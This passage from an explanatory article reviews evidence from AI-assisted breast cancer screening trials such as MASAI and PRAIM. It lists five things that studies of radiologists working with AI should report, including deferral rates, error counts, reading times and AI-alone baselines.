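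Recorded decisions can't show whether people learn to use an AI better over time. In MASAI, detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the AI and came to trust it more. Subtracting the first report's totals from the final ones leaves 94 cancers with AI and 59 without among the last 26,000 or so women. With so few cancers, the apparent improvement could be chance.

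The 16 MASAI radiologists all worked at one unit, most had more than five years of experience, and they recalled few women by international standards. Results could differ in a programme with less experienced readers or different equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives an example of the equipment problem from a UK study of Google's mammography AI. In a simulation on past mammograms, replacing the second reader with the AI raised detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. The researchers then ran the AI at 12 sites without affecting patients' care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the AI's thresholds.

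A larger trial under way in England will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### What a sound study should report

These studies suggest five things that readers need in order to judge a team of people and AI:

- The reviewer's accuracy on the deferred cases, as well as on all cases. This can take years to measure. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that PRAIM radiologists rejected were cancers, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.
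- Both types of error, as counts per 1,000 people. A term such as "non-inferior" can hide a large change in false alarms, as it did for CoDoC in England.
- The time each case takes, separately for deferred and other cases. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for normal-tagged examinations, 30 seconds for those without a tag and 99 seconds for those that the AI found highly suspicious. By the average times, leaving out the 56.7% of examinations tagged as normal would save only about 43% of reading time. MASAI counted readings but did not measure time.
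- The deferral rate in use, beside the planned one. Vara, the company that makes the PRAIM software, set it to tag about 60% of examinations as normal, and the actual rate was close to that. The count should include cases that the AI failed to process. There were 368 of these in MASAI, and they went to standard reading.
- Results for the person alone and the model alone, on the same or comparable cases. With one of the two best tuberculosis systems, deferral gave a specificity of 71.7%, compared with 62.4% for radiologists alone. That looks like a success for teamwork until one sees that the AI alone had a specificity of 69.1% and a slightly higher sensitivity. Neither PRAIM nor MASAI had a group in which the AI decided alone, so they show that AI helped radiologists but not whether the radiologists improved on the AI.
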